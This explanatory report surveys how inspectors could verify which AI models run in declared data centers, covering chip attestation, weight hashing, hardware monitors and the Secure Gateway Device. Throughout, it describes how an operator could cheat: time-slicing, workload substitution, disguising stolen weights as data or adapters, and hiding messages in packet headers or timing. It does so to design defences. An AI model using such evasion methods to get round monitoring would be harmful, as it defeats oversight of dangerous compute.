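# Verifying Which AI Models Run in Declared Data Centers

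## What inspectors would be checking, and how an operator could cheat

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program works through huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software, is called inference. Language models generate tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token takes another pass of arithmetic through the weights. Ordinary processors do this too slowly to serve many people at once, so companies use accelerators, which are chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that do this arithmetic in bulk. A large AI data center houses thousands of accelerators.

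An accelerator can run any model whose weights fit in its memory, and a group of accelerators can run a larger model together. The operator (the party that runs the data center) can replace one model's weights with another's without changing the building, the number of chips or the cabling, so an inspector could count every accelerator on the site and still not know which model is running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, point out that finding a data center is far from knowing how it is used. Testing the company's public products would not identify every model either, because it would miss any that the company does not offer to the public.

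Inspectors would start with the chips because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, computing hardware is physical and countable, whereas data and algorithms copy easily, and few companies have enough hardware for the most advanced models. A declared data center is one whose operator has reported its existence and activities to whoever oversees the rules. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the report includes the model weights, the training code, the usage data and figures on how heavily the hardware was used. The operator would submit all this through technology that lets inspectors test the material without being able to take it away.

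A rule that allows only registered models lets governments refuse a model before it is deployed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches such a rule for a possible agreement between the United States and China. Developers would report each model during and after training, and nobody could deploy it, even internally, until it was on a whitelist. Models might have to pass a standard set of safety evaluations to be whitelisted. The unauthorized weights might then be a model that failed the evaluations, one that its developer never submitted, or one stolen from a foreign developer, which the thief could hardly register as their own.

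National registers of this kind already exist. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reports a total of 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026. The regulator requires live applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The register covers services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that its figures are not a count of models. A filing number on a product page records only which model the provider claims to use and is not evidence of which weights the servers hold.

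International inspections of the kind that Cankaya and Baker and colleagues describe remain proposals. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no enforcement or verification mechanisms, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the two presidents later reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement contained it.

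### Time-slicing and workload substitution

An operator could cheat by time-slicing, which means running undeclared work on the same chips as the declared work, either in its gaps or in turns with it. Suppose a company declares a cluster of accelerators that serves a chatbot, and demand is heavy in the afternoon but light at four in the morning. In the quiet hours, the operator loads a second model built on stolen weights, uses it to search for security holes in other people's software, and unloads it before demand rises. Everything the company declared about the chatbot is true, but the declaration omits the second model.

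An operator could also alternate between declared and hidden work in turns shorter than hours, or run both at the same time. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes an evasion in which hidden training runs as a second process alongside the declared inference, using whatever capacity the inference leaves spare. A second model doing inference could share the chips in a similar way if there is enough memory for both models.

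Workload substitution means declaring one model and running another in its place. The company declares that a certain rack serves its registered chatbot, but runs the stolen model there all day and records the output as the chatbot's. The chips are busy with inference, as an inspector would expect from the declaration, and the volume of output looks normal. The false records could expose the substitution, because an inspector could give the registered model a recorded prompt and check whether it produces the recorded answer. Time-slicing leaves no such false record, so an inspector would have to notice what is missing from the records.

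The two methods overlap if inspectors require the recorded work to account for the chips' full capacity. An operator that time-slices must then either understate that capacity, so that the hours spent on undeclared work don't leave a gap in the records, or pad the records with chatbot traffic that never ran. Padding is a false declaration of what the chips ran, so a check for substitution could catch it.

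### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors have long made the same distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2013) describes its task under comprehensive safeguards agreements as verifying both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. Correctness means that no nuclear material has gone missing from declared activities, and completeness means that there are no undeclared activities elsewhere. The agency uncovered Iraq's covert weapons programme in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that the agreements should be designed to verify both, according to a US Department of Energy (2021) booklet on safeguards.

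In a data center, correctness means that the declared model did the declared work, and completeness means that nothing else ran. Starting from an IAEA framework, Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four subgoals. The table applies them to a rule that allows only registered models.

| Subgoal | What inspectors must establish | How an operator would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses are accurate | It records a stolen model's output as the registered model's |
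| 1.B | Declared uses, if accurate, obey the rule | It openly declares a model that never received approval |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale use | It runs a stolen model in the gaps of the declared work |
| 2.B | There are no undeclared large clusters | It runs a stolen model in a hidden data center |

For a rule about registration, checking 1.B is nearly clerical, since inspectors can compare the declared weights with the registered ones. Subgoal 2.B, the search for hidden sites, requires different methods, such as tracking chips from the factory. Checking which model runs in a known and open data center therefore falls under 1.A and 2.A. Strictly speaking, workload substitution breaches both, because an undeclared model ran in place of the declared one, but inspectors would most naturally catch it under 1.A because the record is false. Time-slicing breaches only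 2.A.

A method that works well for one subgoal may do nothing for the other. If inspectors test a thousand recorded answers and find them all genuine, they have learned nothing about unrecorded work. Checking for hidden work can also depend on verifying the declared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation a trusted power meter could rule out, assuming that the declared computation really ran. A meter cannot confirm that by itself, so the paper leaves it to other techniques. Without the assumption, the operator could explain any amount of electricity use by declaring more work.

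Researchers disagree somewhat about how finely inspectors need to look. Baker and colleagues do their accounting at the level of large-scale use, which they define as the amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. Cankaya thinks that totals, such as the overall split between training and inference, reveal too little to check rules like whitelisting, and wants evidence that can identify every individual pass through a model. Cankaya seems right that totals aren't enough to tell which model is running. The registered chatbot and the stolen model both do inference, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the split between training and inference.

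### An operator that cheats only in secret

The literature assumes that inspectors would face a capable opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the problem as the American and Chinese governments each verifying that the other keeps to a bilateral agreement, and expects attempts at evasion to come from well-resourced states. Cankaya assumes a stronger opponent, treating the operator as a government that works with all its domestic companies and has the best cyber capabilities in the world.

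Against an enemy like that, perfect prevention is probably out of reach. What makes the problem more tractable is that such an operator has something to lose. It wants to stay in the agreement and enjoy the other side's restraint while breaking the rules itself, and this only works if nobody finds out. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary: one that will cheat if it expects to get away with it and otherwise behaves. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) adopts the same opponent for checks on AI computation. Cankaya states the resulting condition outright. Cheating is deterred when

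$$p \times C > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ is the cost to the operator of getting caught, and $G$ is what it expects to gain. Equivalently, $p$ has to exceed $G/C$. If exposure would cost an operator twenty times what the cheating is worth, any detection chance above 5% is enough. If the gain is larger than the cost, no inspection regime will deter, however good it is, because $p$ cannot exceed 1.

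Inspectors generally have a better chance of catching an operator the longer it cheats. If each day of cheating carries an independent 1% chance of exposure, the cumulative chance is about 60% after 90 days and about 97% after a year. The operator's gain usually grows over the same period, so this helps most where cheating benefits the operator only after a long run. These figures also depend on the assumption that each day's chance is independent. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could build a replica of the inspection equipment and rehearse in private until an evasion works reliably. Such an evasion might be as likely to succeed on day 300 as on day 1.

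The operator needs to defeat only one subgoal, and Baker and colleagues observe that a rational cheat will choose the one where detection is least likely. The $p$ that matters is therefore roughly the lowest for any subgoal, so even an excellent test of the records does little to deter cheating if time-slicing is easy to hide. Baker and colleagues add that small violations spread over several subgoals could complicate this.

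Excuses also lower $p$. A mismatch between a record and a test might come from cheating, a bug in the inspectors' software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. An operator who can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction will avoid any penalty even when the cheating is detected, but if inspectors treat every glitch as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand for typical errors and agreeing in advance on steps of escalating disclosure that end in a clear attribution, though the paper doesn't specify the procedure. The inspectors don't control the cost $C$, which depends on whether other governments would really respond with sanctions, export controls or an end to their own restraint.

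An honest operator also has reasons to resist inspection. Its weights are among its most valuable assets and can be stolen by copying, and its servers process customers' prompts and documents. Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about the inspector too, treating it as another government working with its own companies to steal weights, code and training data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes operators' reluctance as a "transparency-security tradeoff" and notes that even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. Operators would therefore reject the simplest check, in which the inspector copies the weights and compares them with the register. The inspector is presumably a covert adversary too, meaning that it wants to avoid being caught stealing. Cankaya's design relies on this by letting the operator monitor everything the inspector's devices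 send out.

### A site with 10,000 accelerators

A single hypothetical case makes the checks easier to compare. An operator declares that all 10,000 accelerators in its data center are serving one authorized model. Each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second, so the site can produce 20 million. The operator secretly diverts 2% of this capacity, equivalent to 200 accelerators, to a model built on stolen weights. That is enough to produce 400,000 tokens a second, or about 35 billion a day.

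These are round figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Real output per chip varies widely with the model, the length of the prompts and the number of users a chip serves at once, and a stolen model larger than the declared one would produce fewer tokens on the same hardware. Even so, if an automated agent used 50 tokens a second, the diverted 2% of a large site could run 8,000 agents around the clock.

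The operator could dedicate 200 accelerators to the stolen model, or it could take about 29 minutes a day from every accelerator on the site. It also has to decide what to record. With workload substitution, the records show the full 20 million tokens a second, but one token in fifty comes from the wrong model. With time-slicing, they show 19.6 million, all genuine, and the operator could explain the missing 400,000 by claiming slack demand or a few machines down for repair.

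The case is deliberately hard. Two hundred accelerators fall well short of the thousands that Baker and colleagues set as their threshold, although after 20 months the total computation would exceed the lowest reading of it (2,000 chips for two months). They accept that leaving out small deployments has a drawback, since a frontier model may be dangerous even when run at small scale. Of the technical approaches they review, they think security features on the chips and devices that copy network traffic might still detect a deployment this small. They doubt that power meters and similar sensors would, because a small deployment could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

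## Proving on the chip which weights were loaded

Baker and colleagues consider security features inside the accelerator the most transparent way to check what a chip is doing, because these features have direct access to its code and data. Other technical methods have to infer this from outside the chip. The most relevant feature is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software or data it has loaded, using a key that never leaves the chip. An inspector could use attestation to learn which weights a machine has loaded without seeing or copying them.

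### From a key in the chip to the register

Inspectors would compare hashes of the model weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. Nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, so an operator can share it without revealing the model.

1. The manufacturer embeds a private key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the private key, but anyone can check the signature.
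2. When the machine starts, a small piece of built-in code hashes the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after. The hardware keeps these hashes in a log that software can extend but not rewrite.
3. The program that serves the model hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the evidence.
4. The inspector sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number, which proves that the report is fresh and not a stored copy.
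5. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the software hashes against a list of approved programs, and the weight hash against the register of authorized models.

The measured start-up in step 2 is what makes the weight hash believable. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a report for a research training programme, describes it as a chain of trust in which each stage measures the next before handing over control. When the machine loads a program with hash $m$, the hardware updates the log from $L_{\text{old}}$ to

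$$L_{\text{new}} = H(L_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. An operator who starts an unapproved program cannot remove it from the log afterwards, because there is no practical way to find a later entry that would bring the log back to its expected value. Many chips also have secure boot, which refuses to run firmware without an approved signature. Secure boot limits what can run, while measured start-up records what did run.

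Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, estimate that an ordinary processor takes several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes and can take tens of minutes as a model approaches a terabyte. They propose using a hash tree. Suppose a program cuts a terabyte of weights into 1,024 blocks of about a gigabyte each. It hashes each block, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes, then 256, and after ten rounds a single root hash for the whole file. Many processors can share the work on the blocks. If one block changes, the program has to recompute only that block's hash and the ten above it. The register would also have to fix the block size and file format, since the same weights divided or formatted differently give a different root.

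Spoczynski and Melara propose having the accelerators do the hashing, which they claim would take under a millisecond per gigabyte. That would mean reading more than a terabyte a second, roughly the full memory bandwidth they give for a GPU, so an accelerator that is also serving users would probably take longer. Even a much slower rate would cut the check from minutes to seconds.

The register has to list permitted models, because a thief could get around a list of forbidden ones by changing one weight by a negligible amount, which would produce a new hash. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that if the hashed file is secret, a match confirms only that "something with this digest [hash] is running". Somebody therefore has to make sure that the hash on the register belongs to the model that passed the safety evaluations.

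Imamura proposes running the evaluation in an attested environment, which signs the hash of the weights together with the score. The registrar could then trust that the score came from those weights without receiving them. The prototype scans a Python script for security flaws rather than evaluating a language model. Imamura concedes that a developer could run many audits and submit only the favourable ones, so the registrar would have to prescribe which tests to run.

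### What current accelerators attest to

The latest data-center GPUs can produce a signed report that identifies the chip and covers its firmware and security settings. The report does not cover the weights. Evidence about them comes from software on the server's main processor, which has its own attestation.

This proof depends on confidential computing, a hardware mode that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an AI service whose software runs in a virtual machine isolated in this way. Attestation covers the virtual machine's image and the software it may run, including the expected hashes of the model files. At start-up, one program checks that the GPU is genuine and in its secure mode, and another hashes the downloaded weights. The model loads only if both checks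 succeed.

In Imamura's version, the server hashes whatever weights it loads and puts the hash in the signed evidence. This suits inspectors better because they can read the weight hash directly instead of deriving it from the software image. In both designs, inspectors trust the weight hash because they have checked the program that computed it. Imamura assumes the server software is open source, so anyone can examine it. A company that serves its models with private code would have to show that code to the inspectors or give them some other reason to trust it.

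The hardware for this already exists. Imamura says Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations support confidential computing, and Baker and colleagues list Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the companies that have implemented or announced their own versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A cooperative operator could therefore use today's chips to provide evidence of which weights it loaded, but that evidence depends on software the operator chooses to run. Spoczynski and Melara want the accelerator to hash the weights inside a protected environment, but in 2025 they still listed hardware attestation of that step as a future capability.

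### What a matching hash proves

If a server in the hypothetical data center with 10,000 accelerators reports a hash that is on the register, inspectors know that an approved program loaded an exact copy of a registered model's weights file. They still don't know whether that model produced the answers in the operator's records, because the operator could run it on an attested server while recording answers from a stolen model elsewhere.

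*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) closes this gap with a second kind of statement. Its system hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs a statement for each computation that ties the weight hash to the input, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's text) and the output. If an operator had to supply such a statement for every recorded answer, inspectors could check correctness from the signatures. With only the start-up hash, they would need other evidence, such as results from re-running a sample of the work.

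A hash taken at start-up also gives little evidence of what happens to the weights afterwards. Spoczynski and Melara warn that if the main processor checks a file and the accelerator uses it later, someone with access to the memory could change the weights in between. Hashing on the accelerator shortens that interval, and repeating the hash during operation would shorten it further.

It is harder to establish that the reports are complete, because the operator could hide computation even if every report the inspectors received were genuine. The operator could shut down the attested software for 29 minutes a day, run the stolen model on an ordinary system and then restore everything. It could also keep 25 servers, each with eight accelerators, out of the scheme and list them as under repair.

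Baker and colleagues propose to address this with workload certificates, signed records of everything a chip has run. Permanent secure boot would force the chip to make them, and a counter in protected storage would reveal whether the operator had deleted any. Alternatively, the chip could slow down unless inspectors regularly confirm they have received its certificates.

Inspectors could also demand fresh attestations at unpredictable times. If they pick one server and one moment at random each day, they have a 2% chance of catching the hidden work, whether the operator uses 25 servers full-time or every server for 29 minutes a day. Over 30 days, the chance of catching it at least once is about 45%, or 99.8% with ten demands a day. This assumes that the deadline is too short for the operator to restore the declared model and that the operator has no plausible excuse for missing it. A server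 could not rehash a terabyte within such a deadline using its main processor, so it would have to answer with the hash from start-up. Inspectors would then have to trust that the attested software had kept the weights unchanged since start-up.

An operator might also hide weights inside the attested environment. Accelerators process weights as ordinary numbers, so a program could receive a second model disguised as customer data. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the operator declares which memory locations will hold the weights, and the system software checks that claim against the code and the data moving through the chip. They list making this check reliable against deliberate disguise as an open research problem. They also worry about clusters that mix compliant chips with chips that keep no records, and suggest that each chip should require a certificate from its neighbours before working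 with them.

### Which copies count as the same model

Operators often change a model after its developer has finished training it, and every change produces a new hash. They may quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a terabyte of weights to 250 gigabytes, often with only a small loss of quality. They may also fine-tune it, training it further for a particular job, or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the behaviour of an unchanged base model. Spoczynski and Melara say that a typical production deployment may have to verify dozens of variants a day. If the register contained only the original model, an honest operator would constantly fail the check.

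Quantization is the easiest case because it is a mechanical procedure. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a separate work from Imamura's similarly named one, a program in an attested environment quantizes the original weights and signs the hashes of both versions. A registrar can then accept the second hash as that of a quantized copy of the original, without evaluating the copy from scratch. When the operator later loads the copy, the attested software recomputes the copy's hash and stops if it doesn't match the signed one.

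The same method could show which registered model a fine-tuned version came from, but not whether the new version should be authorized. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or teach it a dangerous skill, so the original's evaluation results may no longer apply. Governments would have to decide which kinds of fine-tuning require a new evaluation. Evaluating every variant could overwhelm the registrar, but exempting them all would let an operator register a harmless model and then train it to be dangerous.

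The register also has to cover adapters, because adding one doesn't change the hash of the base model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* deals with this by computing one hash over the base weights and the adapter together. If a company has three quantized versions of a model and twenty adapters that work with all of them, registering every combination takes 60 entries. Registering the parts separately takes only 23, but it would let the operator combine parts that nobody has evaluated together.

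Ignoring adapters would be worse. If a stolen model has the same structure as a registered one, the operator could subtract the registered weights from the stolen weights and call the difference an adapter. The server would load the registered base, pass the check, then add the difference and run the stolen model.

### Moving the record into hardware

With current designs, the weight hash exists only if the operator runs the attested software. Several proposals would have the chip, or a device next to it, record which weights were loaded regardless of what software is running.

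The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in 2023 to verify compliance with rules on training. Ruiloba Portilla describes a protocol of this type in which a chip hashes and signs the weights in its memory at random intervals during training, and the hashes go into a log. Inspectors can later use the log to identify which chips trained a given model. The developer also gives the inspectors a transcript of the training run, which they check by repeating the training.

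Snapshots could be even more useful for inference because the weights do not change. If each of the 10,000 accelerators took one snapshot a day at a random moment, about 200 snapshots would fall within the hidden work, and one unregistered hash would be enough to raise the alarm. With a large model, each accelerator holds only a slice of the weights, so the register would need hashes of the slices. A hash tree could supply these if its blocks matched the slices. The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory, so an operator that managed to disguise them would defeat the snapshots as well.

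*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), mechanisms that could be added to AI accelerators. Scher and Thiergart summarize the general design as a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the accelerator may communicate with. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) adds a protected clock, authenticated messages between the compliance processors of different chips, and an enclosure that disables the chip if it detects tampering.

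Designers can make a separate processor for these functions simple and secure without slowing down the accelerator. Scher and Thiergart think that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then retrofitted to existing chips. A device that can disable accelerators gives power to whoever controls it, and a rival state might use that power for sabotage. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve disabling an accelerator.

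The link between an accelerator and its memory would be the most revealing place for a monitor, since the chip fetches its weights over it. Manufacturers put accelerators and their memory in a single package, so the monitor could be a memory chiplet, a small extra piece of silicon between the two. It could hash weights as they passed, without relying on the operator's software to report them. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping this link would be very difficult, because it carries terabytes a second and engineers would have to redesign cutting-edge components. A memory chiplet would therefore have to wait for a new generation of accelerators. It would also have to distinguish weights from other data on the link, such as the intermediate results the chip stores while writing an answer.

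| Approach | What records the weights | Use with existing chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested server software | A program that the main processor has measured | Yes, if the chips support confidential computing | Leaves no record of work done outside the attested software |
| Weight snapshots | The accelerator's firmware | Perhaps, through a firmware update | Must find weights that the operator has disguised |
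| FlexHEG | A secure processor beside the accelerator | One version, in the view of Scher and Thiergart | Its enclosure has to withstand a state |
| Memory chiplet | Extra silicon between the accelerator and its memory | No | Needs a redesigned package and very high speed |

### Whose chips and whose keys

All four approaches rely on chips in the operator's building. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor usually decides which firmware a chip will accept. If the United States inspected a Chinese data center full of Huawei accelerators, it would be relying on Huawei's keys and Huawei's account of what the firmware does. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia chips in an American data center. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the vendor to the inspectors, but the vendor could still have hidden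 something in the circuit itself.

Checking the circuit is laborious. Inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the published design. A modern chip has up to about 100 layers, and the process destroys it, so inspectors could do this only for a random sample. A match would show only that the factory had followed the design, so inspectors would still have to examine the design for backdoors.

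Attackers also have many opportunities to tamper with a chip before it reaches the data center. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain company Flashbots, estimates that as many as ten parties may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery. The proposal in the *flex HEGs memo* does not cover the security of the assembly chain. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for checking chips from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single method gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks carried out by neutral third parties, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage.

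Attackers with physical access to the hardware have already undermined attestation on current platforms at low cost. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party with no reason to cheat host the machines that produce audit certificates. This might work for evaluations before registration, which could run on a few machines, but it cannot work for checks on everyday inference, because the operator under inspection has physical access to the accelerators.

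Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation accelerators would hold up. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. They also see a conflict specific to on-chip checks. Because the same chip runs the model and produces the evidence, improving its security can delay or slow down a product whose buyers mostly want speed.

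### The case for on-chip checks

Supporters of on-chip checks accept much of this criticism but still think the checks are worth developing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stresses that manufacturers already ship most of the necessary functions. iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers generally did not design these products to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access, and proposes strengthening them in stages.

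In the short term, firmware updates could give exported chips an early form of operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically for the chip to keep working. The next step would be tamper evidence, meaning that any attempt to open or alter a chip leaves a permanent mark. Stopping every attack would be much harder, and CNAS leaves that goal to later generations of chips. It thinks tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time. This approach suits cases where the operator will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. If the operator altered 200 of its 10,000 accelerators, inspectors who examined 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it altered all of them so that each could run the stolen model for 29 minutes a day, any accelerator they examined would show signs of tampering.

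Tamper evidence does not help against cheating that leaves no mark. A manufacturer working with the operator might have kept a copy of the private keys or built in a backdoor. To detect this, inspectors would need to check the factory and the design. Attacks through software flaws may also leave the enclosure untouched, although a firmware update can fix some of these flaws.

The other difficulty is time. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could build adequate security into AI chips with 18 months to four years of work. Getting enough of the new chips into data centers could take about another four years, for a total of roughly five and a half to eight years from the decision to start. Replacing old accelerators before they wear out would be faster but expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.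 At the same price, replacing the hypothetical data center's accelerators would cost $300 million.

CNAS argues that the long lead time is a reason to start early, since governments could install the features now and decide later whether to use them. It adds that only a few allied countries would have to coordinate, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That control makes it easier to get the features into the chips but harder to get a rival to trust them. Accelerators designed and made in China would need a separate arrangement. Baker and colleagues suggest relying at first on methods that are closer to ready and phasing in on-chip checks over a longer period, though they say the existing features may turn out to be secure enough.

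## Recording all traffic in and out of the data center

New security features could take years to reach the chips in data centers, but working data centers already produce records. The software that serves a model usually logs when each request arrived and which model answered it, and may also store the prompt and the answer. Inspectors could ask for these logs and test some of the entries.

The operator can falsify the logs because it controls the logging software. If it runs a stolen model on 200 of its 10,000 accelerators, it can turn off logging on those machines, and every remaining entry will be genuine. It can also write entries after the fact. If an inspector asks on Friday what the site was doing at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, the operator has had three days to fabricate the records.

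A commitment stops the operator from inventing answers later. For example, the operator could send the inspector a hash of each minute's log as soon as that minute ends. The log stays secret, but if the operator changed it later, it would no longer match the hash. The inspector chooses which minutes to check only after receiving the hashes, so the operator has to fix the whole log before it knows which parts will be checked. The operator can still commit to an incomplete log, so commitments alone don't prevent omissions.

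To catch omissions, inspectors need a record made outside the operator's software. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without letting the operator alter the copy. If taps cover every cable between the site and the outside world, they will record any answers the stolen model sends to users elsewhere, whether or not the operator logged them. The operator then has to account for those answers. If it claimed they came from the chatbot, that would be workload substitution, which inspectors could expose by re-running the request. For work whose results leave the site, inspectors therefore only have to check that the operator's account is correct, because the taps already reveal anything left out.

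### One request through the Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents the most detailed design, called the Secure Gateway Device. It is designed to give the inspector a hash of everything that enters or leaves the site, while making it hard for either side to smuggle information through the device itself.

When a customer sends the chatbot a question, the request crosses the internet in encrypted form, and a gateway at the edge of the data center decrypts it. The Secure Gateway Device sits between this gateway and the servers, so the traffic passing through it is readable. The answer takes the same route back. A large site would probably need many of these devices, each covering some of the links.

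Computers send data over a network in packets, each with a payload (the content) and a header containing delivery details such as addresses and sequence numbers. The operator could hide messages in header fields whose values the sender can choose. For example, a computer picks a port number when it opens a connection. Picking port 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one sends one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. To prevent this, a component called an active warden overwrites these fields with new values and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still reach the right place.

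The new values have to be random, because predictable sequence numbers would let an attacker hijack connections. But whoever supplied the random numbers could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol. The operator's generator produces a number $r_O$ and the inspector's produces $r_I$. Each side sends the other a commitment to its number, and only then do both reveal them. The warden uses

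$$r = r_O \oplus r_I$$

where $\oplus$ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If either side chose its number at random, $r$ is random too. The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk beforehand, so packets don't have to wait for them.

The operator could also hide a message by sending packets slightly early or late, or by varying some property of the light in the fiber that an ordinary receiver ignores. The device therefore holds packets briefly and sends them out again on a fixed schedule, for example every 10 milliseconds. This is short compared with the roughly 30 milliseconds a model takes to produce a token. The operator could still encode information in the order of packets from different connections, so Cankaya and colleagues would also fix the order of the connections and the number of packets each one sends per interval.

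A hash processor then computes one hash over the payloads of a group of packets and sends it to the inspector over a separate fiber. The inspector has to trust this processor, but the operator has no reason to, because the processor handles customers' prompts and might leak some of them in its output. A passive fiber splitter solves this problem. In its simplest form, the splitter is two glass fibers fused together so that part of the light goes down each. It has no electronics to reprogram, and Cankaya's system overview suggests that both sides could check it under a microscope.

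The splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the hash processor sends out. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the inspector received those hashes and nothing else. The operator also passes the hashes through its own re-timing device to block hidden signals in their timing. The inspector might suspect that this device alters the hashes, so another splitter after it sends a copy back to the inspector's equipment for comparison.

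The main advantage of this arrangement over attestation is that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both sides would still have to inspect the splitters and the wiring.

### What each side keeps

The inspector has a long list of hashes and the time at which each one arrived. The operator keeps the plaintext of the hashed traffic and a manifest, which is an index of what each stretch of hashes covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the site sends out an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The manifest would record that one hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and that the next hash begins with the remaining 40.

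Cankaya's overview describes a private and a public version of the manifest. The private one can include the tokens themselves. The public one, which the operator may choose to give the inspector, has only general labels, such as that one run of hashes is an answer to a prompt and the next is a file download. Inspectors could use the labels to choose which kind of traffic to check. Opening the hashes would test whether the labels are accurate.

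When the inspector picks a hash, the operator has to produce the matching plaintext inside a secure facility that releases only a verdict. If the plaintext is missing or gives a different hash, the operator fails the check.

The number of packets each hash covers is a compromise between storage and the work needed to check a hash. If each hash covered only one packet, the inspector would have to store an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean re-running a month of work.

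Very small groups also make the hashes easy to guess. If a packet held a single token in a fixed format, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up the answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate how far this attack reaches. A specialized chip of the kind used to mine bitcoin can compute about $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ hashes in a month. If each token has $V$ plausible values, the longest sequence that the chip can exhaust in that time is

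$$n = \frac{\log(5.2 \times 10^{20})}{\log V}$$

With $V = 200{,}000$, the attack reaches about four tokens. Real text is more predictable, and with only 1,000 plausible choices for each token, the attack reaches about seven. The paper recommends sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing larger groups of packets, such as 100 at a time.

The operator's storage is the larger burden. Cankaya and colleagues estimate it for a site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that the service sends each token to the customer the moment it is ready, wrapped in a message with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. A single word then takes up about 200 bytes:

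$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 200\ \text{bytes} = 40\ \text{GB per second}$$

Over a year this comes to about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The operator would need 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each, which would cost roughly €22.5 million at about €500 per drive. By one estimate, this is less than 1% of the cost of such a site. For the hypothetical site with 10,000 accelerators, the drives would cost a tenth as much, about €2.25 million. These figures cover only the drives, not backup copies or the servers to run them. In the worst case of one hash per packet, the inspector would have to store another 200 petabytes.

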